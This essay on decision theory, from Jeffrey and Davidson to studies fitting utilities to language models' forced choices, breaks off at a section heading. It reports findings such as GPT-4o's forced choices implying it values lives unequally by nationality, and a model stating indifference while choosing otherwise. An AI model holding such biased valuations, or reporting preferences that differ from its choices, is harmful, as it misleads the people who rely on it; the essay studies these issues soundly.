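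We can distinguish one noisy credence from two credences by varying the sure payment. With one noisy credence, the share of samples that take the gamble falls gradually as the sure payment rises past 25 points. With two, the share drops at 10 points, stays near a half until 40, and then drops again. We would not see this difference if we tested only 25 points. We would also not see it in one-word answers at temperature 0, because the model then gives the same answer every time and the switch from the gamble to the sure payment looks equally sharp in both cases.

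## Jeffrey's theory, which needs no gambles

Agents in Ramsey's and Savage's theories have to rank gambles that tie outcomes to unrelated events. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. To rank this act, an agent has to imagine that rain has effects she knows it doesn't have.

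The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory without such gambles in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The theory lets an agent keep her actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey considered its main advantage, according to Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990).

Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions. She prefers A to B if she would rather learn that A is true than that B is. Her acts are in the ranking too, because choosing an act means making a proposition true, but so are propositions she can't control. As Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing you can't affect the weather.

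### How averaging yields a credence

The desirability of a proposition, in Jeffrey's theory, is the value of its being true. It is the average desirability of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. In one of Broome's examples, someone who goes for a swim might get cramp. Suppose the swim has a desirability of 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and her credence that she will get cramp if she swims is 0.1. The desirability of the swim is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If that credence rises to 0.4, the desirability falls to −2, although she likes swimming and dislikes cramp as much as before.

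If A and B can't both be true, the rule is:

des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

Here P is the agent's credence and des is desirability. The rule lets us work backwards from desirabilities to credences. A tautology is a proposition that must be true, such as "tomorrow will be sunny or it won't". Learning it is no news at all, so we can set its desirability at 0. Suppose that for Clara, "tomorrow will be sunny" has a desirability of 3 and "tomorrow won't be sunny" has −1. Exactly one of them is true, so together they must average out to the tautology:

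P(sunny) × 3 + (1 − P(sunny)) × (−1) = 0

Clara's credence in sun must therefore be 0.25. She thinks sun is a third as likely as no sun, so the utility of sun would be three times as far above that of no news as the utility of no sun is below it.

An interpreter, however, starts with Clara's ranking, not with the 3 and the −1. If all we know is that she ranks sun above the tautology and the tautology above no sun, any credence in sun between 0 and 1 will fit. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that a rich enough ranking yields numbers for both credence and desirability. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must meet two further conditions.

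If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers one to the other, the averaging condition requires her to rank "A or B" between them. If she is indifferent between them, she must rank all three equally. Broome notes that this condition is much weaker than the independence condition, which covers mixtures with any probabilities we choose. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them.

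The impartiality condition concerns a test for equal credence. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 3, and a third proposition C, incompatible with both, has a desirability of −1 and a credence of 0.3. If A's credence is 0.1, "A or C" has a desirability of (0.3 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0. If B's credence is also 0.1, "B or C" has a desirability of 0 too. But if B's credence is 0.2, the desirability of "B or C" is 0.6, because B has more weight in the average. So an agent who is indifferent between A and B, and between "A or C" and "B or C", must think A and B equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever C we use.

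This explanation of the condition relies on the averaging rule, which the theorem is supposed to derive. Broome finds this unsatisfactory but says Savage's test for equal credence has the same fault. In notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

### Two sets of numbers for one ranking

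Ramsey's coin lets an experimenter compare credences whatever the prizes are, but Jeffrey's test works only on propositions that the agent finds equally desirable. It can't directly show whether she thinks a good proposition is more likely than a bad one, so more than one set of credences can fit her preferences.

We can construct a second set for Clara by multiplying each credence by (1 + 0.2 × desirability) and dividing each desirability by the same factor. The factor is 1.6 for sun and 0.8 for no sun. The table also includes a coin toss that she doesn't care about and considers independent of the weather.

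| Proposition | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.25 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.875 |
| Not sunny | 0.75 | −1 | 0.6 | −1.25 |
| Not sunny, and the coin lands heads | 0.375 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.25 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new credences obey the laws of probability. The averaging rule still holds, because each proposition's credence times its desirability is the same as before (for sun, 0.25 × 3 and 0.4 × 1.875 are both 0.75). Every preference also stays the same, because a higher old desirability always gives a higher new one. We therefore can't tell from the ranking whether Clara's credence in sun is 0.25 or 0.4.

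Clara's two descriptions disagree about what she thinks more likely, even though both use ordinary probabilities and the same decision rule. On the first, she is less confident of sun than of "not sunny, and the coin lands heads", while on the second she is more confident of sun. Some disagreement of this kind is inevitable because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two probability functions on an infinite domain that put all propositions in the same order are the same function. So the two descriptions can't be treated as different notations for the same beliefs. Elliott could treat Zynda's rescaled credences that way because they kept their order and came with a new decision rule.

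We could have used another number in place of 0.2, as long as the factor stays above 0 for every proposition in the ranking. The choice is therefore wider when Clara's desirabilities cover a narrower range:

| Range of Clara's desirabilities | Credences in sun that fit her ranking |
|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | between 0 and 1 |
| −10 to 10 | between 0.175 and 0.325 |
| −100 to 100 | between 0.2425 and 0.2575 |

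In the first row, sun is the only thing Clara cares about, and we can't tell from her preferences how likely she thinks it is. If her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, 0 is the only number we can use. Her credences are then unique, and so are her desirabilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. Both limits must be absent, because with a lower limit of −4 and no upper limit, for example, 0.2 would still work.

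Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks that no agent should have such preferences, and cites the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Broome replies that the paradox needs a gamble that attaches prizes to chosen probabilities, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't include such gambles.

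Even if unlimited desirabilities are possible, an interpreter would struggle to recognise them. An agent who has them can't rank any proposition as best or worst, but Broome points out that agents with limited desirabilities can also lack a best and a worst. Jeffrey stated an exact condition for unlimited desirabilities, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque.

### What the ranking settles

Some of Clara's credences are the same on every description. The factor is always 1 for a proposition with a desirability of 0, so her credence in heads stays at 0.5. If she finds two propositions equally desirable, the ranking also fixes the ratio of her credences in them, because both credences change by the same factor.

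It can also settle some comparisons between unequally desirable propositions. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, and Z is better than both and incompatible with both. If "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z", Clara must think X more likely than Y, because X lowers the average more even though it is no worse than Y. But this leaves many comparisons open, especially between very good and very bad propositions.

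Joyce shows that these gaps can hide incoherent beliefs. An agent with limited desirabilities might be more confident in X than in Y, and also more confident in not-X than in not-Y. No probability function fits both comparisons, yet her preferences could still meet all of Bolker's conditions. So even if a language model's preference ranking met those conditions, an experimenter who had only the ranking couldn't conclude that the model's credences were coherent.

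Joyce rejects the view that an agent has only the beliefs her preferences reveal. On that view, an incoherent belief of this kind couldn't exist, and there would be no fact about whether Clara's credence in sun is 0.25 or 0.4. Joyce objects that this makes belief depend on strength of feeling. As the second table shows, Clara's credence would become more definite if she cared more intensely about other things. Like Eriksson and Hájek with their monk, Joyce thinks that people can have opinions about what is likely however weak their desires are. An interpretationist could accept this and still look for more evidence, since a theory of everything Clara does would cover more than her preferences.

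### Comparisons of confidence and conditionals

To fix this, Joyce starts with two rankings, one of preference and one of confidence. The confidence ranking orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, without assigning numbers, and must meet its own conditions. For instance, if Z is incompatible with both X and Y, the agent must be more confident in "X or Z" than in "Y or Z" exactly when the agent is more confident in X than in Y. Joyce proves that if each ranking meets its conditions and the two fit together, exactly one set of credences fits both.

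One extra comparison may be enough to fix all the credences, as in Clara's case. Suppose we ask her which is more likely, sun or two coin tosses both landing heads. She doesn't care about the tosses, so every description that fits her preferences gives two heads a credence of 0.25. If she thinks they are equally likely, her credence in sun is also 0.25, which rules out the second description. Only one multiplier is then left, so every other credence is fixed too.

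Richard Bradley also uses Joyce's theorem. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) starts from rankings of both belief and desire. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) starts from preferences alone, but adds conditionals to the things an agent ranks, such as "if it's sunny, there will be a picnic".

Suppose Clara's desirability for a sunny day with a picnic is 7, and for sun in general it is still 3. On Bradley's rule, the desirability of the conditional is the improvement a picnic would make to a sunny day, multiplied by the credence in sun: (7 − 3) × 0.25 = 1. On this first description, Clara is indifferent between the conditional and any other proposition with a desirability of 1. On the second description, the desirability of such a proposition is 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, and that of the conditional is (2.92 − 1.875) × 0.4, or about 0.42, so she should prefer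 the proposition. We can therefore use her actual preference between the two to determine which description to reject.

Conditionals resemble Ramsey's gambles, but Clara only has to say which one she would rather have true. Bradley's uniqueness proof still needs the strong assumption that, for any two propositions, some further circumstance would make the first exactly as desirable as the second. Bradley defends a similar assumption when discussing Ramsey, arguing that however good something is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it isn't good. Joyce finds the assumption problematic in an earlier version of Bradley's theory. Bradley concedes that it is strong but says that its only role is to make the proof easier.

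Joyce's remedy seems easier to use, since agents can say which of two things is more likely without imagining other circumstances. But an interpreter has to trust what agents report about their own confidence, and Bradley thinks Ramsey was suspicious even of comparative reports. We could do without the reports by letting Clara choose whether to win a prize if it is sunny or if two coin tosses both land heads, but that is the kind of gamble Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

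### From choices to a ranking of propositions

Even a complete record of an agent's choices may not give us Jeffrey's ranking. Broome describes a game between two people who think very alike. Each gets 5 if both act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that player gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are one of the players and are 90% confident that the other will do whatever you do. Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. You would rather learn that you will act nice, because this would be evidence that the other player will too.

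But your act has no effect on your twin's, and you get more by acting nasty whatever your twin does. Most decision theorists therefore think a self-interested player should act nasty. If you do, an interpreter who assumes that you choose the more desirable proposition will get your ranking backwards. Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory works well as an account of what an agent values, even if it is mistaken about what to choose. This gives an interpreter a reason to ask which of two propositions the agent would rather learn is true, instead of relying on which act she picks.

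The theorem also needs a huge domain of propositions. The domain must include the negation of every proposition in it except the tautology, whose negation is impossible and so isn't ranked. It must also include every "or" combination, even of infinitely many propositions, and be atomless, meaning that every proposition divides into more specific ones without end. The swim divides into a swim with cramp and one without, the swim with cramp into one where the swimmer drowns and one where she doesn't, and so on. So no proposition describes a final outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. The averaging condition also excludes any proposition with a credence of 0, since joining it to another with "or" would leave the other's desirability unchanged.

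In practice, an interpreter has answers about only a finite list of sentences. Coin tosses can make the list finer, since ten tosses divide "tomorrow will be sunny" into 1,024 more specific propositions. But the person or language model answering would then have to rank very long sentences joined by "or" consistently. Coin tosses also wouldn't help with an agent who cares only about sun, because her credence in sun could still be anything between 0 and 1. The interpreter must also know which proposition each sentence expresses. Donald Davidson later tried to do without this assumption.

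## Davidson's method of ranking sentences, applied to a language model

Suppose an experimenter offers someone a horse if a coin lands heads. To count her answer as a choice about a gamble, the experimenter has to know that she takes the words to connect the coin with the horse, which requires already understanding a good deal of her language. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, regards this as the gap in Ramsey's method. The subject chooses between sentences, and the experimenter assumes that the sentences mean the same to both of them. Davidson had helped run one such experiment, the one with the ZOJ and ZEJ die. According to Piers Rawling (2003), in *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson had also worked out Ramsey's technique independently before learning that Ramsey had done so first.

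Jeffrey's theory does not need the gambles, but we still have to know which proposition each of her sentences expresses.

We can't work out what a speaker's words mean before we work out what she believes, because what she says depends on both. If a stranger says "It's snowing" in the rain, she may be wrong about the weather, or "snowing" may be her word for raining. Similarly, whether she leaves her umbrella at home depends on both what she believes and what she wants. In a paper first published in 1980 as "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action", Davidson tries to work out an agent's meanings, beliefs and desires from one kind of evidence, namely which of two sentences the agent would rather have true.

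We could have this evidence without understanding the sentences. We might know that Clara would rather have sentence 12 true than sentence 31 without knowing what either is about. Davidson does attribute an attitude to her, but he doesn't assume that we know what her attitudes are about. He therefore isn't defining belief and desire in terms of bodily movements alone.

### Finding the word for "not both"

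To apply Jeffrey's procedure, we need to know which propositions are negations of others, and which combine others with "and" or "or". If we could pick out Clara's words for "not", "and" and "or", we could apply the procedure to sentences we don't otherwise understand.

When Davidson lectured on the theory in Uppsala in 1980, he had no way of picking them out. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980), in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala*, report that he called this an unsolved problem, and they doubted that the project could be carried out. Davidson had published a solution by 1985, and he thanks the logician Stig Kanger for showing him why an earlier attempt wouldn't work.

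The solution uses the fact that every truth-functional connective can be built from "not both". A connective is truth-functional if the truth of the whole sentence depends only on whether its parts are true. "And" is truth-functional, but "because" isn't, since even if it rained and the road is wet, the road may be wet for another reason. We can write "not A", for example, as "not both A and A", and "A or B" as "not both not-A and not-B".

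Suppose Clara joins sentences with the word "zev". We assume that it is truth-functional, but it could be any of the 16 connectives that join two sentences. Rawling gives a simplified version of Davidson's argument, which goes like this. We find two sentences for which "A zev A" and "B zev B" have different ranks. Doubling a sentence therefore can't always produce a truism, or always a contradiction. We also find that "A zev A" has a different rank from A, so doubling doesn't leave the meaning alone either. It must negate the sentence. Only four readings of "zev" do that, and they disagree about "A zev (A zev A)":

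| Meaning of "A zev B" | What "A zev (A zev A)" then amounts to |
|---|---|
| Not both A and B | A truism |
| Not B | A |
| Not A | Not A |
| Neither A nor B | A contradiction |

If the long sentence has a different rank from both A and "A zev A", that rules out the two middle readings. Rawling needs one more premise to rule out "neither", and suspects that Davidson was relying on it too. Jeffrey leaves contradictions out of the ranking, so if Clara ranks the long sentence at all, it must be a truism, and "zev" means "not both".

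Davidson's own version also uses a consequence of the averaging rule. A sentence and its negation can't both be better than a truism, or both worse, because its value is an average of theirs. So "A zev (A zev A)" should never rank below both A and "A zev A", or above both, whatever sentence A is.

Once we know what "zev" means, we can identify the other connectives. If "nix A" has the same rank as "A zev A" for every A we try, "nix" means "not". A single match would prove little, since unrelated sentences can be equally desirable.

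Rawling points out that the argument hardly uses preference. It needs only some sign that two sentences aren't equivalent, and a difference in rank is one of many. He also calls the assumption that "zev" is truth-functional quite strong. An interpreter who assumed the same of "because" would misread the word from the start.

### From confidence to meaning

Once we have identified the connectives, we can use Jeffrey's method to find Clara's desirabilities and credences. Suppose she finds sentences K and L equally good, and better than a truism, but would rather have "not K" true than "not L". Then she must be more confident of L, because it is worse to learn that a good thing won't happen if you were expecting it. If K and L both have a desirability of 3, "not K" has a desirability of −1, and "not L" has a desirability of −3, the averaging rule gives her a credence of 0.25 in K and 0.5 in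 L.

As in Jeffrey's theory, her ranking still leaves some freedom in these numbers. Davidson accepts this because he expects the same freedom in interpreting words. We can often change the meanings we assign to someone's sentences if we also change the beliefs we attribute to her.

At this point we may know that Clara is 90% confident of sentence 12 without knowing what the sentence is about. To find out, we watch what changes her confidence. In Davidson's example, an agent is confident of "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready, and not otherwise. We then try out the hypothesis that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready.

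This hypothesis assumes that Clara is usually right about the coffee. Davidson took the assumption from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who called it the principle of charity. Lepore and Ludwig explain in *Davidson* that it gives the interpreter a way into the circle of belief and meaning. We treat her beliefs about her surroundings as mostly true and work out what her sentences mean from what prompts those beliefs. In a later version of the principle, we ask what we would be responding to if we were in her place. Davidson thinks charity is unavoidable, since the alternative is to find her unintelligible.

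Sentences about things nobody can directly observe have to be interpreted through their connections to other sentences. If Clara's confidence in sentence 40 rises whenever she becomes more confident that the barometer is falling, sentence 40 may be about a storm. Davidson wanted decision theory because tracing these connections requires knowing how confident she is in each sentence, not just which sentences she accepts. The finished interpretation is a finite set of rules, modelled on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth, that uses the parts of each of her sentences to give the conditions under which it is true. The rules would also cover sentences she has never uttered.

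More than one set of rules may fit the evidence. Davidson considers reading "Wilt is tall" as meaning that the shadow of Wilt is the shadow of a tall thing. That reading is true exactly when Wilt is tall, so no evidence about when the sentence is true could count against it. Rawling replies that other evidence could. If the speaker points at Wilt rather than at the ground when using the name, we have a reason to prefer the ordinary reading.

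Davidson compares the choice between interpretations to the choice between feet and metres, which record the same lengths in different numbers. Rawling doesn't think the comparison works. When we change from feet to metres, the objects stay the same. When we change interpretations, a belief about Wilt may become a belief about a shadow, and a movement that was a signal may become a scratch with no belief behind it. Only the agent's dispositions to behave stay fixed. Rawling concludes that if there is nothing more to beliefs than the evidence provides, there are no beliefs, only a convenient way of keeping track of behaviour. He avoids denying that there are beliefs by allowing that facts about them can go beyond all the evidence. An interpretationist can't easily accept that, and would do better to look for evidence, such as pointing, that narrows the choice of interpretation.

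### A study for a language model

A language model seems a good subject for this method, because we can ask it to compare thousands of pairs of sentences. Experimenters already ask models to choose between outcomes described in English, but take the meanings of the descriptions for granted. In the following hypothetical study, we try to recover some of those meanings from the choices.

An experimenter writes the sentences in English, collects the model's choices, and replaces every simple sentence and every connective with a code before passing the results to an analyst. The analyst can see, for example, that item 7 consists of item 2, a connective labelled k4, and item 3, and how the model ranked the items. She has to work out which labels stand for "not", "or" and "not both". The sentences should also include a few connectives that aren't truth-functional, such as "because", to test whether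 she can tell them apart from the others. The experimenter then checks her answers against the original English.

The simple sentences should describe things that the model is unsure of, since Jeffrey's theory can't rank anything with a credence of 0. Suppose we tell the model that exactly one of three projects will get a town's surplus money. A model that fits the theory might have these credences and desirabilities:

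| Sentence | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital gets the money | 0.2 | 6 |
| The hospital or the library gets it | 0.5 | 3 |
| The library gets it | 0.3 | 1 |
| One of the three gets it | 1 | 0 |
| The hospital or the stadium gets it | 0.7 | −0.43 |
| The library or the stadium gets it | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| The stadium gets it | 0.5 | −3 |

Seven sentences make 21 pairs. If we ask about each pair ten times in each order, using a fresh context every time, we need 420 questions. Repeating this with five different wordings would bring the total to 2,100.

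The averaging rule requires each "or" sentence to rank between its two parts. If it doesn't, where it falls gives a clue to what the model is doing instead:

| Rank of "A or B", when the model prefers A to B | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Between A and B | The model averages, with or without using credences |
| Level with A | It reads "A or B" as an offer to choose |
| Above both | It picks whichever sentence is more likely to be true |
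| Below both | It avoids vague or long sentences |

The third row matters because we ask the model "Which would you rather have true?" in English, and it may misinterpret the question. Davidson says that if we detect preference in the wrong way, the theory will yield nothing intelligible. This is right about a model that confuses "rather have true" with "more likely to be true", because "A or B" is never less likely than A, whereas in a preference ranking it falls between A and B. But if a model always picks the sentence it would rather have false, its ranking is upside down and every "or" sentence still falls between its parts. We would find the right connectives and credences but get all its desires backwards. To catch this mistake, we would need to see what the model does when it can bring something about.

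A model could pass the test in the first row without using credences, by placing "A or B" halfway between A and B however likely each is. To check, we can change the odds. In the table, the model prefers "the library gets it" (1) to "the hospital or the stadium gets it" (−0.43). Suppose we add to the prompt that most councillors favour the hospital, so that the model's credences in the hospital and the stadium become 0.5 and 0.2. On the same scale, "the hospital or the stadium gets it" is now worth (0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 3) ÷ 0.7, or about 3.4, and the preference should reverse. A model that always uses the midpoint gives that sentence 1.5 both before and after, so its preference doesn't change.

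We chose these sentences knowing that only one project could get the money, but the analyst doesn't know that. She can still run a version of the averaging test for which she only has to understand the connectives. Whatever A and B mean, "A and B" and "A and not B" can't both be true, and if A is true, one of them must be. So A has to rank between them.

### Wording, order and character

The analyst treats a difference in rank as proof of a difference in meaning, but a language model may rank equivalent sentences differently. If it ranks "the hospital or the library gets it" above "the library or the hospital gets it", for example, the argument about "zev" can no longer rely on differences in rank.

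Suppose "A zev A" means the same as A, but the model tends to avoid repetitive sentences. It will then rank "A zev A" below A, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that "A zev A" means "not A". She can guard against this by including sentences that the model dislikes. Negating a disliked sentence should move it above the truism, whereas an aversion to repetition would move it down. This check works for a bias we have thought of, but the model may have many others that we haven't, and the long nested sentences needed to identify "zev" give those biases many chances to affect the rankings.

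As with Ramsey's gambles, a model that tends to choose whichever option comes first may look indifferent when we ask in both orders. We might then mistake unrelated sentences for equivalent ones.

Developers also train chatbots to play a character, so a model that puts the hospital first may only be doing what a helpful assistant would do. This matters less for the meanings than for the desires, because an actor who plays a miser still uses "gold" to mean gold. We could test this by asking the model to answer as a football fan who wants the stadium. Its desirabilities should change, while its connectives and its credences about the council's decision should stay the same. If the credences change too, we have measured what the model takes a football fan to believe.

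A character that claims to have no preferences would be harder to deal with. If the model ranks every sentence equally, its ranking satisfies the averaging rule, but the analyst can't use it to identify any words.

Even with the codes, the analyst still relies on some knowledge of meaning, because the experimenter divided the text into sentences, decided which words were connectives, and knew which part of the model's output was an answer. Someone starting from an unknown language would have to discover all of this. The coded study is still worth doing because it tests the step from rankings to connectives, which Davidson found hardest.

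### Words and things

The coded study stops before Davidson's last stage, where the interpreter connects sentences with what prompts them. A model that receives only text gives the interpreter little to observe at this stage, because its confidence in "The coffee is ready" responds only to other sentences in its context window.

In a 1990 essay, Davidson discussed Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the volume containing the essay, he held that the test can show whether the machine gets a language's grammar right, but not whether it means anything by what it produces. To tell that, the judge would have to see how the machine's words are connected with things that both the judge and the machine can observe. Davidson also thought that a speaker must have a history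 of dealings with such things and with other people to mean anything.

Many current models accept images, so we could put a cup of coffee in front of a camera, take it away, and see whether the model's confidence in "There's a cup on the table" changes accordingly. That would supply the kind of evidence Davidson asks for, but not the history he requires. One could reply that models inherit a history from the people who wrote their training text, who had seen cups. But Davidson seems to mean the speaker's own history. It also isn't obvious why the interpreter should care about the past if the present connections are reliable enough to support predictions.

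### What the method was for

Davidson accepts that no one has ever learned a language by asking for preferences between thousands of unknown sentences. He calls his procedure a conceptual exercise and says it doesn't directly explain how people come to understand each other. He wanted to show that someone could in principle work out an agent's meanings, beliefs and desires from evidence that presupposes no knowledge of any of them. Rawling adds that even the order of the stages isn't meant literally. A real interpreter guesses meanings, beliefs and desires at the same time and revises the guesses together.

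Davidson's view requires only that an agent with the right pattern of preferences could be interpreted in this way, so the practical obstacles to studying language models don't refute it. Whether a given model has that pattern is a separate question, which the hospital and library sentences could help answer.

Davidson allows for lapses, but only against a background of preferences that mostly make sense. Rawling explains that if someone seemed to ignore the rules of preference everywhere, we should conclude that we weren't tracking preference at all. By that standard, if a model ranked "or" sentences haphazardly, its choices would be evidence of something else, such as habits of phrasing, rather than of incoherent desires. An experimenter who wants to report that a model's preferences are incoherent therefore has to show first that most of them make sense.

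## Utilities fitted to forced choices between states of the world

Experimenters who assume they know what sentences mean, an assumption Davidson did not make, can start by finding out what a model values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with 500 outcomes described in English and 23 models, 18 of which anyone can download. The outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

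Each question describes two outcomes, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only the answers "A" or "B". In most of the experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and combined the answers from both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they didn't ask about every pair. A program fitted provisional utilities to the first answers and then chose further pairs, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had rarely been compared.

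### A utility that varies from one choice to the next

An ordinary utility function implies that an agent always chooses the better outcome, so it can't describe a model that chooses the kayak in 14 trials out of 20. Mazeika and colleagues use a random utility model, which goes back to the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying between occasions according to a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion, the agent chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, the formula is:

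chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.36, and a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances add up to 1, so the chance of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. If the kayak's mean were 2.4, the chance would be Φ(2), or about 0.98.

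The program fits the means and variances to the recorded choices, and the researchers test them on pairs it hasn't used. Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the unused choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

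Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

So these models seem to rank the outcomes fairly consistently. The gaps between the fitted numbers are harder to interpret, because preferences between outcomes that are sure to happen determine only their order. The random utility model estimates the gaps from inconsistency, placing two outcomes close together if the AI system often changes its choice between them. Ramsey's method uses gambles to measure the gaps instead, and the two methods can give different results.

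### Lotteries with stated and unstated odds

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utility fitted to a lottery matches its expected utility. They included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each in the same way as to any other outcome. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and nothing has −0.4, the lottery's expected utility is 0.4, so a fitted utility of 0.7 would be an error of 0.3. The average error was smaller for more capable models. Since the fitting procedure doesn't force the two numbers to match, a small error is evidence that the gaps between utilities are meaningful. A large error would be harder to interpret, because the AI model might not follow the expected utility rule or the random utility model might estimate the gaps wrongly.

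Other lotteries had no stated odds. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be an average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by the model's own credences about which Democrat would win if one did. This is Jeffrey's averaging rule, and more capable models again came closer to satisfying it.

Suppose only two Democrats could win, and the model gives their victories utilities of 2 and 0. It gives "a Democrat wins" a utility of 1.5. If its credence that the first candidate wins, given that a Democrat wins, is 0.75, it follows the expected utility rule exactly. An experimenter who assumed even odds would expect a utility of 1 and record an error of 0.5. A recorded error could therefore come from how the model values the outcomes, from an unusual belief about the candidates, or from the experimenter misjudging the model's beliefs.

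If we let the credence be anything from 0 to 1, every utility between 0 and 2 satisfies the rule. We could work backwards from 1.5 to a credence of 0.75, as in Ramsey's formula, but then the rule would fit automatically. To test the rule, we need separate evidence of the credence, such as a bet. Mazeika and colleagues take the small errors as a sign that capable models do more than insert stated probabilities into a formula. This is plausible, but a model might also rate "a Democrat wins" close to the typical Democratic candidate just because the descriptions are similar.

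### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, separately tested the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. To test completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and checked whether the model chose the same option. To test transitivity, they looked for cycles in the model's preferences, including in moral choices such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life. To test continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a lottery that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the lottery and didn't switch back. To test independence, they checked whether mixing the same third lottery into both options changed the model's preference.

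Models that reasoned in writing before answering met the conditions more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without written reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic or game-theoretic settings therefore lacks a sound basis.

The continuity and independence prompts, however, told the model to maximize its monetary gain. Because the experimenters supplied the utilities, the results show how well a model follows an instruction, not whether it has coherent preferences of its own. One independence question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option has a better prize at the same odds, so this is much easier than Allais's choices. Andrews (2026) also points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for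 a finite set of options. The continuity test instead checks that a model doesn't switch back and forth between options as the lottery improves.

The completeness and transitivity prompts didn't always set a goal, so they reveal more about the model's own choices. Even then, the choices can be hard to interpret. When Tak and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30 option. Anyone who saw only the answer would take it for an ordinary preference for more money.

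### Models that always pick the first option

If a model chooses "A" in both orders, Tak and colleagues count this as a failure of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues count it as indifference, which completeness allows. In their example, GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car and chose whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities predict choices better.

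This is good evidence that GPT-4o responds to the outcomes, but it doesn't show that $3,000 and the car are equally good. The model may lean towards "A" unless the other option is clearly better. In that case, a wide range of sums would look equal to the car, and a stronger lean would widen that range.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B strongly favored one of two identical portfolios, scoring almost zero on a test of whether a model treats them alike. These two models also had the largest failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option shouldn't affect how an agent compares the first two. Every model did worse on this condition than on some of the others, though most largely met the axioms overall.

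Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" can also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to say that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances, and between 48.2% and 100% of the stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model.

Whether a model can express indifference matters for the result in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives, fitted a curve to the utilities for each country, and calculated which numbers were equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test with the same countries and a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, in which GPT-4o valued all the lives equally. When the experimenters removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared again.

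Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. It may answer neutrally because it was trained to say that all lives matter equally. But an agent with no preference still has to choose when the format requires it. If GPT-4o were indifferent between one Japanese life and one American life, though, adding a second American life should be enough to settle its choice. An exchange rate of ten to one suggests a real tendency in its forced choices, even if that tendency disappears when the model can answer that the lives are equal.

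### Making one of the outcomes better

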